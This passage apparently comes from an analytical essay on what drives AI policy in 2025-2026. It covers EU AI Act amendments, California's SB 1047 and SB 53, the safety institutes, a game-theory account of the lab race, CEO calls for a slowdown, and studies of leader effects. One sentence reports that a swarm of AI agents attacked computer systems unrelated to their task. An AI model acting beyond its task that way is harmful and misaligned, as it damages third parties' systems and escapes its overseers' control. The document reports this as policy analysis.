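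In February 2025 Vice President Vance criticised Europe's "excessive regulation" at a summit in Paris. In June Poland was preparing to propose that ministers "stop the clock" on the EU's AI Act, according to Helzer and Torres (2025) of the US Chamber of Commerce, which supported the idea. Other member states and the Commission's technology chief were also open to a delay (Andrews, *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear*). Technology founders and investors who wanted a pause quoted Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, in a statement (MLex, *European CEOs call to pause EU AI Act*, 2025). Then 46 executives, from companies including Airbus, ASML and Mercedes-Benz, asked for a two-year delay (The Star, *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules*, 2025). The Commission at first declined, but by November it was considering a delay, and an unnamed official said that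 it had been "engaging" with the Trump administration over the Act (Nolan, *EU considers weakening landmark AI Act amid pressure from Trump*, 2025).

So many people asked for a delay that it is hard to name one whose silence would have prevented it. Each of them probably fails Greenstein's action test, unlike Sacks on the day of the cancelled signing. The Commission could have prevented the delay by making no proposal, but its members decide collectively.

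On November 19, 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law to amend the Act. Like the Act itself, it needed the agreement of Parliament and a qualified majority in the Council. The Council settled its position on March 13, 2026, and Parliament followed on March 26 by 569 votes to 45, according to Conventus Law. Both accepted new dates for the high-risk rules but disagreed about AI inside products such as medical devices and toys, which Parliament wanted to leave mainly to the separate safety laws for each product. Twelve hours of talks failed early on April 29, according to Bracy (2026), *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms*. Without a deal, the high-risk rules would have started on August 2 as planned, which neither side wanted. They reached a deal on May 7, and it became law six days before that date in August.

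Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, made the most visible personal attempt to change the outcome. At an industrial fair in Hanover he promised to free industrial AI from the Act's restrictions. Table.Media's *Industrial AI* (2026) reported that by April 23 the member states had refused to weaken those rules. Bracy's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules* reported that the May deal took machinery out of the Act's direct reach but left in medical devices, toys and other products, with a procedure for removing overlaps later. Parliament's negotiator Brando Benifei had warned that moving every product sector would split the law into twelve separate regimes. Merz, who leads the EU's largest economy, got only one of those twelve sectors moved. Machinery might have stayed in too without German pressure, so he may well have made a small difference.

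According to Vaid's *EU reaches tentative deal on simpler AI rules* (2026), critics thought the deal was a concession to business, while an industry association told Bracy it was a "missed opportunity". The high-risk rules now start on December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and on August 2, 2028 for those built into products. Most of the other rules stayed in place. The executives had also asked in their letter for a pause on the rules for general-purpose models, according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*, but they did not get one. On August 2, 2026, the Commission's AI Office gained the power to demand documents from the makers of these models, test the models and impose fines. Requirements to label chatbots and deepfakes took effect the same day, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*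 (2026) reported.

The Omnibus even strengthened parts of the Act. It widened the range of AI systems that the AI Office supervises, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). It also banned AI tools that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

The history is better evidence for the theory of veto players than for path dependence, because the law changed mostly where governments and Parliament agreed. Path dependence seems to fit the pattern too, since the rules for general-purpose models had applied for a year and the high-risk rules did not yet apply. But the labelling requirements did not yet apply either, and they went ahead. The high-risk rules also covered many more European companies, and the technical standards for meeting them were unfinished.

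Enforcement of the EU AI Act is less secure than its text. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its new powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In late August the office sent its first formal requests for information, including to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data (Mondaq, *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). In November the Commission was still gathering information from OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, while campaigners pressed it to move on to evaluations and fines (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). When the ban on sexual deepfake tools took effect on December 2, three member states had not yet appointed regulators, and nine of the ten most popular websites offering such tools were still reachable (UA.News, *EU ban on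 sexualized deepfakes takes effect*).

A few officials decide how strictly to enforce the Act, and foreign leaders can pressure them without changing its text. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price", as Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

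### California's two bills

In California, one person did stop an AI bill, and a weaker version passed a year later. The legislature approved SB 1047, Senator Scott Wiener's bill on the most expensive AI models, in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. Legislators can override a veto with two-thirds of each chamber but have not done so for more than four decades, so in practice a bill needs the governor's agreement.

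Newsom objected in his veto message that the bill singled out the largest models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether a model was used in a risky setting. He asked a group of experts for advice, and in a June 2025 report they favoured transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Wiener based a second bill, SB 53, on similar ideas, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

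| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, at a cost above $100 million | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; the main duties fall on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million |
| Published safety plan | Required | Required |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Yes | No |
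| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Yearly independent audits | Required from 2026 | Not required |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |

SB 53 still singles out large models, so Newsom's stated objection to SB 1047 cannot fully explain why he rejected that bill and accepted this one. SB 53 dropped the provisions that could have stopped a release or opened a company's safety work to outside auditors. Perhaps Newsom had always preferred a weak law to no law, and no law to a strong one. In that case the legislature could get a law only by weakening the bill, much as the president in the testing example has to settle for 29 days. The politics had also changed. Anthropic, which gave SB 1047 only guarded support, endorsed SB 53.

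The legislature's calendar let lawmakers take up the subject again within a year. But it took a particular senator to use that opportunity, and a particular governor had already removed the strongest provisions. Now that SB 53 is law, repealing it would require both the legislature and a governor, so the same institutions protect it unless one of the federal attempts to override state AI laws succeeds.

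A state law can still be easily weakened before companies adapt to it. MacCleery writes that Colorado's broader AI Act lost its duty of care, its ban on algorithmic discrimination and its impact assessments after more than 150 industry lobbyists worked against it. Few companies could yet have built their business around those rules, so the forces Pierson describes would have done little to protect the law.

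### The AI safety institutes

The British and American AI safety institutes had much less protection than either law. Each government announced its institute in November 2023 as an office inside an existing department, with no statute of its own, so a later minister could change its work without legislative approval.

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded Britain's AI Safety Institute to test advanced models and study their risks. Labour kept the institute after winning the July 2024 election. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute, said that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and gave it a new team on criminal misuse. Much of its work stayed the same, since it had studied security risks such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons from the start.

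The American institute changed more. The Biden administration placed it in the Commerce Department, and in August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to new models before and after release. Trump revoked Biden's main AI order on his first day back in office, but the institute remained. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He kept its voluntary testing of models for dangerous capabilities and also told it to resist foreign regulation that he considered a burden on American companies. The centre also began publishing evaluations of Chinese models.

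When Mythos alarmed officials in April 2026, the government already had a civilian office with experience testing models, which strengthened the Commerce Department's claim to lead the work. But the June order made the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) responsible for setting up the classified tests, and the Brennan Center describes Commerce's role as consultative.

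### Whether they survived only in name

The two institutes' staff, agreements and methods gave later leaders, including those who disliked the institutes' original purpose, options they would not otherwise have had. If the new governments had closed the institutes, officials would have had to recruit specialists, negotiate access to models and develop tests from nothing, probably over many months, while companies went on releasing models. This comparison is a fair way to test the objection that an institution has survived only in name if a new leader can rewrite its mission.

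The objection is right that an institution's mission can change while the institution survives. People who wanted the American institute to protect the public from a broad range of AI harms could not rely on it to keep doing so, and an analyst who checked only whether the office still existed would have missed the change. A statute can protect a mission better. Anyone who wants to rewrite the purpose of the EU AI Act must persuade the Commission, the member states and Parliament, and Merz's experience suggests that even a powerful leader may get little from them.

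But statutes protect an agency's mission much better than its ability to carry it out. Congress created CISA in 2018. According to the Brennan Center, the Trump administration has since cut its staff by a third, forced out nearly all of its senior career officials and proposed cutting its budget by a further $700 million. CISA still has its legal duties, and the June order added more, but it has far fewer people to do the work.

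## The view that competition decides for both

A third group doubts that anybody could have chosen otherwise, which people who credit leaders and people who credit institutions both assume. They argue that a company that slows down loses customers to one that doesn't, and that a country that slows down falls behind its rival, so whoever is in charge will make much the same decisions under almost any rules.

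This argument belongs to an older debate about technological determinism, the idea that technology follows its own course and society adapts to it. Scholars mostly use the term to dismiss an opponent, but in *On Technological Determinism* (2015) the political scientist Allan Dafoe defended a limited version. He argued that societies can use or refuse a technology in many ways, but that economic and military competition works against those whose choices leave them poorer or weaker. He thought competition might determine the broad direction of a technology while people still have plenty of choice in a particular company or year. Almost all the evidence from 2026 concerns a few companies over a few months, the scale at which the theory predicts least.

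A related argument is that authority has moved from states to companies. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, observes that a small number of private companies now decide what frontier AI to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it. If those companies are racing, governments have to accept the results. But Chesterman stresses that states keep formidable powers over markets, infrastructure and the companies themselves. The US government used one of these powers when it froze Anthropic's best models in June, and it could use them again to take back some of these decisions.

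### A game with two companies

A simple game shows how competition could keep people racing even if they would all prefer to slow down. Companies A and B each choose to slow down or race. The table uses invented numbers to show how good each outcome would be, first for A and then for B.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both do best if both slow down, because each can then make its products safer without losing ground. The worst result for either is to slow down alone. If A believes that B will slow down with probability p, then:

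Value to A of slowing down = 4p + 0(1 − p) = 4p

Value to A of racing = 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p

Slowing down is better only if 4p is greater than 2 + p, which means p must be above two thirds. So A will race if it sees more than a one-in-three chance that B will, even though it would prefer that neither raced. B makes the same calculation about A.

Game theorists call this an assurance game. A promise from B doesn't change the numbers in the table, but it can still lead A to slow down if it makes A confident enough that B will too. It cannot do so in the better-known prisoner's dilemma, where racing alone is the best result. If racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, the value of racing would be 2 + 3p, which is always more than the 4p from slowing down, so A would race even if it were certain that B would slow down.

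A binding rule changes the payoffs. If a law takes 3 points from any company that races, slowing down becomes the better choice in both games, whatever the other company does. Even a poorly enforced law helps. If regulators catch only half of the companies that race, A needs to be only 17% confident that B will slow down in the first game. The prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game in which A needs to be more than 50% confident.

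As the number of companies grows, it becomes less likely that all of them will keep their promises. Suppose A has four rivals, each 90% likely to keep its promise to slow down, independently of the others, and a single defector would do as much damage as B does in the table. The chance that all four slow down is about 66%, slightly less than A needs.

Which game the companies are in depends largely on whether the first to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would take everything. Trump seems to think so, at least about countries. According to Calea Europeană's *Marile companii americane din domeniul AI au semnat la Casa Albă* (2026), he insisted in September that because of China, the United States could not let fear of the risks slow it down, and that whoever reached superintelligence first would win. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*,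 Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman wrote that they wanted a market in which many companies could succeed, not a race with a single winner.

Countries also have no regulator above them to collect the penalty, so a US law would not bind Chinese companies. Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель* reported that Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese companies at 6 to 12 months at best. On that estimate, American companies could slow down alone for some months, but competition with China limits how long.

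### The calls of September 2026

The companies' own leaders soon described something like the assurance game. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on the industry on September 12 to improve its models more slowly. He wrote that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task in an incident involving the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. He also blamed commercial incentives for a "race to the bottom" that made such risks worse.

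Amodei proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which Anthropic immediately committed to do. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. In the game, the evaluators can raise p because a company no longer has to rely on its rival's own account of what happens in the rival's laboratory.

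The second step has a legal difficulty. Competitors who agree to hold back their products may be forming a cartel, and Amodei wrote that for antitrust reasons it would help if the government mediated or at least enabled the discussions. In other situations, companies can make a promise binding by signing a contract, but here the law may forbid one. Antitrust law, which is an institution, is therefore partly responsible for the trap the companies say they are in.

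Other chief executives agreed unusually quickly. Altman backed the call the same day and promised to admit evaluators too, and Musk wrote that Amodei was right, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026). The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reported that Hassabis thought the direction was correct but the details needed work. Two days later Altman went further, saying that companies did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption and that competitive pressure could not justify recklessness, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*.

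TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* pointed out that none of the leaders had named a forthcoming model that would be delayed as a result, and both Anthropic and OpenAI had released new models that month. But OpenAI had already paused training of GPT-6 Astra for a little over two weeks, and its largest planned training run was reportedly still on hold. OpenAI had slowed down somewhat without a public agreement, which the leaders' statements alone would not have established.

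### The White House accord

The government responded on September 29, when Trump and representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Musk's xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The 308-word text calls for two internal controls: monitoring of each model for dangerous abilities and unintended behaviour, and a team that checks that the monitoring works. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the provisions at length.

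The accord doesn't limit how fast a company may develop AI. The signatories promised to watch their models more carefully, so a company could keep every promise and still race its rivals. The outside evaluators report to the company's own board, so their findings do little to reassure a rival. The companies also agreed to meet to set common standards, and those meetings could build some confidence over time.

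The White House did not directly answer a question about how it would monitor the companies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls*. Sarah Myers West, a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission, noted that the voluntary commitments companies made under Biden had at least contained specific guidelines for tests and transparency reports. David Robinson, who had recently left OpenAI's safety team, called the accord "no substitute for hard law".

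The signatories and their critics already disagreed about whether the accord was sufficient. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks declared that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. The accord may have made a law less likely if a voluntary text satisfied the White House, or easier to write if it gave officials a list of measures that every large company had already accepted.

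### The calls of November 30

The chief executives tried again two months later, although Washington was by then losing patience with them (Curi, 2026, *Washington's message to AI execs*). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed federal legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. It would also restrict the pace of the most advanced development and the use of AI to improve itself. Companies would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, and the government could block training or releases.

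Amodei wanted a law because he thought only a law could ensure that every company complied. A 90-day wait would use up a quarter to a half of the lead over China that he estimates, if it delayed the next model by that long and Chinese companies did not slow down too. He therefore pairs the proposal with tighter export controls on chips.

Altman and Brockman published their statement within hours. They wrote that OpenAI was making important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". A has the same problem with B. They proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and a company would have to prove that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. OpenAI also began publishing its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to help rivals compare progress. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki,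 conceded that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, according to *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, the longer Chinese version of a UA.News article on the two proposals.

Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep AI under human control. By then, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, there had been "no new laws, no real enforcement" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

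The heads of several leading AI companies agreed in public that the race was too fast, but they did not get a common slowdown. Part of the reason may be that agreeing committed them to little. In either game a company gains when its rival slows down, so a chief executive who intends to race has as much reason to call for restraint as one who doesn't. They had also agreed more on the need to slow down than on how to do it. Musk, for instance, backed Amodei in September although he had reportedly argued to Trump against the standards body proposed that summer.

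The other part of the reason has little to do with competition between companies, which better explains why they asked for a law than why they didn't get one. The companies could not impose rules on one another, and the politicians who could have done so did not want to, or at least not yet. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported in mid-September that neither Trump nor Congress was rushing to act.

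A defender of the view can answer that Trump refused because of competition with China, so competition still decided the outcome at a higher level. But Biden faced the same competition and still required developers to share safety test results with the government, a requirement that Trump cancelled. Competition with China may explain why neither president stopped AI development, but it cannot explain why they disagreed about testing.

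Eleven weeks is also a short time to pass a federal law, particularly with an election in the middle. California took a year to replace the bill that Newsom vetoed. Democratic victories in November made safety legislation more likely, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. The absence of a law in early December is therefore only weak evidence that competition rules one out.

### How much room the companies had

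The best evidence against the view is that Anthropic slowed its own work while it was asking for a law. On November 30 Amodei announced that the company would delay pretraining, the long and expensive first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. No security incident prompted the decision, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. As an experiment, Anthropic also began waiting 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable.

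Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be nearly half of a three-month lead. Anthropic will make up some of the lost time because it continued smaller-scale research, as UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reported. The company also moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 other employees. In September OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, at what it called "a real competitive cost".

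A company in the prisoner's dilemma would never do this. In the assurance game, it might if it believed that its main rival was slowing down too. OpenAI's pause could have given Anthropic some reason to think so. The delay may also have cost less than it seems. The journalist Reed Albergotti has argued that slowing down benefits the laboratories financially, because each more capable model costs so much more than the last. Anthropic's shares rose by more than 10% on the day of the announcement, although they were also recovering from a fall the week before.

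Whatever the motive, a chief executive announced a delay of at least six weeks, and investors did not obviously punish the company. This refutes the claim that competition leaves no choice at all, but not Dafoe's version, in which companies that hold back too long eventually lose their influence. A harder test would be whether a company kept to a delay after a rival had overtaken it.

Amodei also disputes the assumption that competition always rewards haste. He describes a "race to the top", in which a company known for a responsible practice attracts better recruits and its rivals then copy the practice. He asks candidates who choose Anthropic for such a practice to explain why to the companies they turned down. He admits that this strategy works best for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the whole field. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*,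 objects that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race on speed as well as on safety, which is not worth it if even the best current safety practices are inadequate. Both may be right, since a company can copy a rival's safety practices without slowing down.

Disagreement among chief executives is weaker evidence of free choice than it first appears. Huang rejects the idea that the industry needs to slow down, but Nvidia earns its money by supplying AI infrastructure, and fewer new models would mean fewer orders. Zuckerberg praised the accord as a significant positive step and had reportedly opposed the standards body, while Amodei wants a law. But Meta's interests also differ from Anthropic's. Meta releases open models that others can build on, and it made more than $60 billion in profit last year, according to Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026).

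Amodei and Altman are a closer comparison, because their companies compete for the same customers at the frontier. Amodei asked Congress for a regulator that could stop a release. OpenAI's November statement set out no role for government and no penalty for companies that ignore the limits, although Altman had welcomed a federal framework in September. The difference is fairly small. Competition may have pushed both men to ask for common standards, but left each to choose who should enforce them.

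### The charge of regulatory capture

Sacks has a simpler explanation for the calls for regulation. He thinks the leading AI companies are attempting regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules or officials that are supposed to restrain it. On September 13 he answered Amodei and Altman by telling them to "go ahead" and slow down. In a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he wrote that their two companies were the frontier and said their lead was growing, so they needed nobody's permission. He added that slowing down was in their own interest, because customers dislike unpredictable models and a serious cyberattack could expose the companies to huge liability. If they insisted on their preferred regulations first, he argued, that would suggest the regulations were their real aim.

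After the November essay, Sacks added that risk assessments and audits are fixed costs, which a large company with one family of models can absorb but the makers of many small custom models cannot. Townhall's opinion article cites as a precedent the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines for 40 years and never approved a new trunk carrier.

Vance is also suspicious, but he does not make quite the same accusation. He said it felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse" when companies begged the government to regulate them, and he told developers that if they were building Frankenstein, they should stop. But in the same interview, he said everyone he knew described Amodei as earnest and not motivated by regulatory capture, according to The Tribune's *Don’t build “Frankenstein” and then ask for government regulation*. IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026) reported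 that he also wanted Congress and the White House to agree on rules that would address the risks and keep the country ahead of China.

Amodei replied in November that the law should apply only to companies at or near the frontier, that states should remain free to go further in most areas, and that complying with the law should not protect anyone from being sued. The last point addresses a complaint in Townhall that his first essay had left out liability. Sacks had asked why the companies don't just restrain themselves, and Amodei wrote that no one should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. The economist Alex Tabarrok offers a more general defence, arguing that capture usually happens slowly and out of sight, and that business loses power over an issue once the public starts to care about it. But some of the lobbying was out of sight until October,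 when a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked, and one of its main lobbyists promised to revise what the draft said about overriding state laws.

Sacks's first argument is strong if a company loses little by slowing down alone, and Anthropic's delay suggests that this is true of a short slowdown. The argument is weaker for a long slowdown, because each company would still have to trust the other, and an agreement between them might be illegal. Showing that the companies would benefit from a rule also doesn't settle whether the rule is bad. In the assurance game, a law raises both companies' results from 2 to 4, so they would ask for it whether or not it also hurt smaller competitors.

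The effect on those competitors depends on the threshold above which the law covers a model, and Amodei leaves that threshold to the regulator. If the regulator raises it as the frontier advances, most startups will never reach it. If it stays fixed, the law would gradually cover smaller companies as computing gets cheaper, and Sacks's objection about fixed costs would then apply to them.

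## Would another person in the same post have chosen differently?

If a few individuals decide AI policy, replacing one of them with the likely alternative should often change the outcome. If competition decides it, the replacement should make little difference, and if institutions decide it, the replacement should matter only where the rules leave the leader a lot of discretion. Nobody can rerun 2026 with another president to test these predictions, but economists have found events that come close to such an experiment for national economic growth.

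### Why ordinary comparisons fail

Comparing a country before and after it changes leaders doesn't reliably show a leader's effect, because leaders tend to change when conditions do. Voters are more likely to re-elect a president in a boom, and coups are rarer when the economy is growing fast. If a slump brings down a government and then ends by itself, the new leader will seem to have caused the recovery. Similarly, voters alarmed by an AI accident might elect a president who promises regulation, but the alarm would have made regulation more likely under any president.

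Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, got around this by studying leaders who died in office from illness or accident. A heart attack or a plane crash doesn't depend on the state of the economy, so the timing of the change of leader is close to random. They excluded assassinations, which political conditions can provoke, and checked that growth in the previous year did not predict the deaths. The choice of successor is still not random, but the successor is at least someone who could plausibly have held the post, which is the comparison Greenstein's person test requires.

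### Leaders who died in office

The data cover 1,108 leaders of 130 countries between 1945 and 2000. Of these, 77 died in office from natural causes or accidents, and Jones and Olken could use 57 of the deaths. The others lacked growth data or came too soon after another leader's death.

For each death, they compared average growth in the five years before with average growth in the five years after, leaving out the year of the death. Growth in these countries had a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points from year to year. Two five-year averages would therefore typically differ by about 3.8 points even if leaders had no influence at all. The question is whether the differences around deaths were larger than that:

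J = average of (observed change)² ÷ (change expected from ordinary fluctuations)²

J should be about 1 if leaders don't matter and higher if they do. It uses squared changes because growth should fall when a good leader dies and rise when a bad one does, so the unsquared changes could cancel out. They nearly did, averaging −0.1 points. In a second test, Jones and Olken ranked the change in growth around each death against the changes at other times in the same country. If leaders matter, the changes around deaths should rank near the top or bottom unusually often.

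The p-values in the table give the probability of a result at least this extreme if leaders made no difference.

| Deaths included | Number | J | p-value for J | p-value for the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 57 | 1.31 | 0.057 | 0.017 |
| Leaders with at least two years in office | 47 | 1.39 | 0.039 | 0.004 |
| Autocracies | 29 | 1.62 | 0.019 | 0.040 |
| Democracies | 22 | 1.00 | 0.460 | 0.106 |

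The value of J also gives the size of the effect:

Effect of a leader = 6.0 × √((1.31 − 1) ÷ 5) ≈ 1.5 percentage points of growth a year

This is the effect of a leader one standard deviation better than average, or better than about five leaders in six. It is very large, since an economy that grows by 3.5% a year instead of 2% will be about a third bigger after 20 years. The formula assumes that leaders are no more similar to their successors than to anyone else. If leaders and their successors are fairly similar, with a correlation of 0.5, the same data imply an effect of about 2.1 percentage points.

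Jones and Olken repeated the test on dates five or six years before the deaths and found nothing unusual, as expected if the method works. However, a sudden death could disrupt a government whoever the leader was. When they skipped the first two years after the year of death, the result weakened for the whole sample (the p-value for the ranking rose to 0.17) but changed much less for autocracies.

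The effect on growth came from the autocracies with the fewest constraints. Changes in growth were highly unusual after the deaths of nine autocrats who ruled without political parties (p = 0.001), but not after the deaths of 15 who ruled with them (p = 0.60). The groups are small, but the pattern is what an institutionalist would expect.

Jones and Olken also looked at policies, which are closer to AI rules than economic growth is. Inflation changed when autocrats died. They found no persuasive evidence of changes in government spending, trade policy or armed conflict, but they had tariff data for only 16 of the deaths.

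### Which leaders made the difference

Although leaders matter in general, it can be hard to tell which ones did. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, estimated the individual contributions of 646 national leaders who had been in power for at least three years. With 95% confidence, they could distinguish only 44 (7%) from an average leader.

Luck makes it hard to measure a leader's effect on economic growth. One estimate puts the standard deviation of leaders' effects at 1.3 percentage points, close to Jones and Olken's figure, while random variation from year to year had a standard deviation of 4.6 points. Averaged over five years, the random variation still has a standard deviation of about 2 points. So if a country grows 3 points faster than expected for five years, its leader probably deserves credit for only about 0.9 of them. A leader would have to serve roughly 12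 years for the random variation to average down to the size of a typical leader's effect, and few elected leaders serve that long.

In simulations, judging leaders by average growth during their time in office gave a typical error of 3.2 points, more than twice the 1.5-point error from assuming that all leaders were equally good. Even the best available method only reduced the error to 1.3 points.

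Easterly and Pennings found no clear effect in some famous cases. Jones and Olken illustrate their argument with China, where growth averaged 1.7% a year under Mao Zedong and 5.9% afterwards. Many people credit Deng Xiaoping with the change, but Easterly and Pennings could not distinguish his contribution from zero, because Chinese growth fluctuated so much and was also high under most other leaders. They acknowledge that their method gives too little credit to a leader who changes a country permanently, because it compares that leader with successors who also benefit from the change.

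### Separating leadership from luck

In *Leadership or luck?*, Berry and Fowler (2021) devised a test that doesn't rely on leaders dying in office. They first measure how much of the variation in an outcome seems to depend on who was in office. Then they shuffle the order in which each country's leaders served, keeping the length of each term, and measure it again. Shuffled terms can't reflect real leadership, so any variation they seem to explain must come from luck or long-term trends. They repeat the shuffle 1,000 times to see whether the real terms explain unusually more of the variation than the shuffled ones.

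Estimates of how much leaders matter need to be compared with estimates made after shuffling the leaders' terms. In large American cities, differences between mayors appeared to explain 60.8% of the variation in local employment, but shuffled terms explained 60.6% on average, so there was no sign that mayors affected employment.

National leaders affected growth (p = 0.003), and a leader one standard deviation above average again raised it by about 1.5 percentage points. The evidence for an effect was reasonably good in countries that had always been autocracies (p = 0.053), stronger in those that had switched between autocracy and democracy (p = 0.006), and absent in those that had always been democracies (p = 0.51).

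The results for American state governors are more relevant to regulation. Berry and Fowler found no effect of governors on income or employment. They did find that governors differed in how much revenue they raised, how much federal aid they obtained and how much property crime their states had. Removing the average difference between Democrats and Republicans hardly changed these results. So individual leaders in a democracy can measurably affect what they control directly, even when they have no measurable effect on the wider economy.

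### Where the findings conflict

The three teams agree that national leaders affect growth, and on roughly how much, but they disagree about democracies. Jones and Olken found no effect in democracies and Berry and Fowler found almost none, but Easterly and Pennings estimate a standard deviation of 1.0 points between democratic leaders, not much less than the 1.35 for autocrats. Leaders of established democracies make up 27% of Easterly and Pennings's sample but 36% of their identifiable cases (16 of 44). Growth is steadier in democracies, which makes a leader's contribution easier to see.

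The studies conflict partly because they classify countries differently. Jones and Olken use a country's institutions in the year before the leader's death, Easterly and Pennings use its average score over decades, and Berry and Fowler use whether it was democratic throughout. Easterly and Pennings may also overstate a leader's effect, because they infer it from how similar growth is across the years of one term, and a four-year boom will often fall mostly within one term whoever is in charge. Jones and Olken may understate the effect, because a leader who dies in a democracy often has a successor from the same party. After Australia's prime minister Harold Holt drowned in 1967, his own party chose the next leader. Their sample also included only 22 deaths of leaders in democracies.

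Even if the effect in democracies is close to zero, institutions may restrain whoever is in office, or elections may produce leaders who are much alike, as Berry and Fowler suggest. A very unusual president would still achieve little in the first case but could change a great deal in the second. Growth statistics can't easily separate these explanations.

### Chief executives

Researchers who study companies have traditionally credited chief executives with a lot of influence over company performance. *How much do leaders matter?*, from the Harvard Digital Data Design Institute, cites a 2010 paper co-authored by Nitin Nohria, a former dean of Harvard Business School, that attributed 14% of a company's profitability to its chief executive. It also cites a Stanford survey in which chief executives attributed 30% of their companies' performance to themselves, and directors put the figure at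 40%.

The best-known study is *Managing with Style* (2003), in which Marianne Bertrand and Antoinette Schoar followed executives who changed companies and asked whether their habits, such as borrowing heavily, moved with them. They concluded that executives have personal styles. The management scholar Markus Fitza later objected that such studies partly measure chance, because estimating a separate effect for each of hundreds of executives means fitting some random noise. He proposed running the same analysis on randomly generated results to see how large the effects would look if executives had no influence.

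Berry and Fowler think Fitza's correction is incomplete because it leaves out trends. Suppose a company's debt rises steadily for 20 years under three chief executives. Each will seem to have had a different policy on debt, even if none influenced it. Berry and Fowler applied their shuffling test to nearly 600 large American companies from 1970 onwards, using the nine outcomes of most interest to Bertrand and Schoar. Only one, the amount of cash a company held, passed the usual 5% threshold. With nine independent tests, there is a 37% chance that at least one would pass by luck. Chief executives had no detectable effect on return on assets, a standard measure of profit.

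This is good evidence against the larger estimates, but it doesn't show that chief executives are irrelevant. The effect on overhead costs narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06) and would be large if real. The test also assumes that leaders affect results only while they are in office, so it would miss a research programme that succeeded under the next chief executive. And large companies choose their leaders carefully, so most of those leaders may be about equally good.

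An AI company's decision to delay a model or admit outside testers could matter a great deal for safety without visibly affecting profits, and none of the nine outcomes resembles such a decision.

### When individuals matter

Many scholars answer that leaders matter under certain conditions. Byman and Pollack's *Let Us Now Praise Great Men* (2001) begins in January 1762, when Prussia was close to defeat by France, Austria and Russia. Then the Russian empress Elizabeth died, and her successor, Peter III, who admired the Prussian king, made peace. Russia's position in the war was the same before and after her death, so the reversal is hard to explain without the change of ruler.

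Byman and Pollack expect individuals to matter most when power is concentrated in one leader, when institutions or outside pressures conflict or point in no clear direction, and when circumstances are changing quickly. The statistical studies support the first condition best, since the largest effects on growth came from autocrats without parties. The other two rest more on case studies. Byman and Pollack used five, including Napoleon's France and Hitler's Germany, and choosing such famous leaders biases the results toward finding that leaders mattered.

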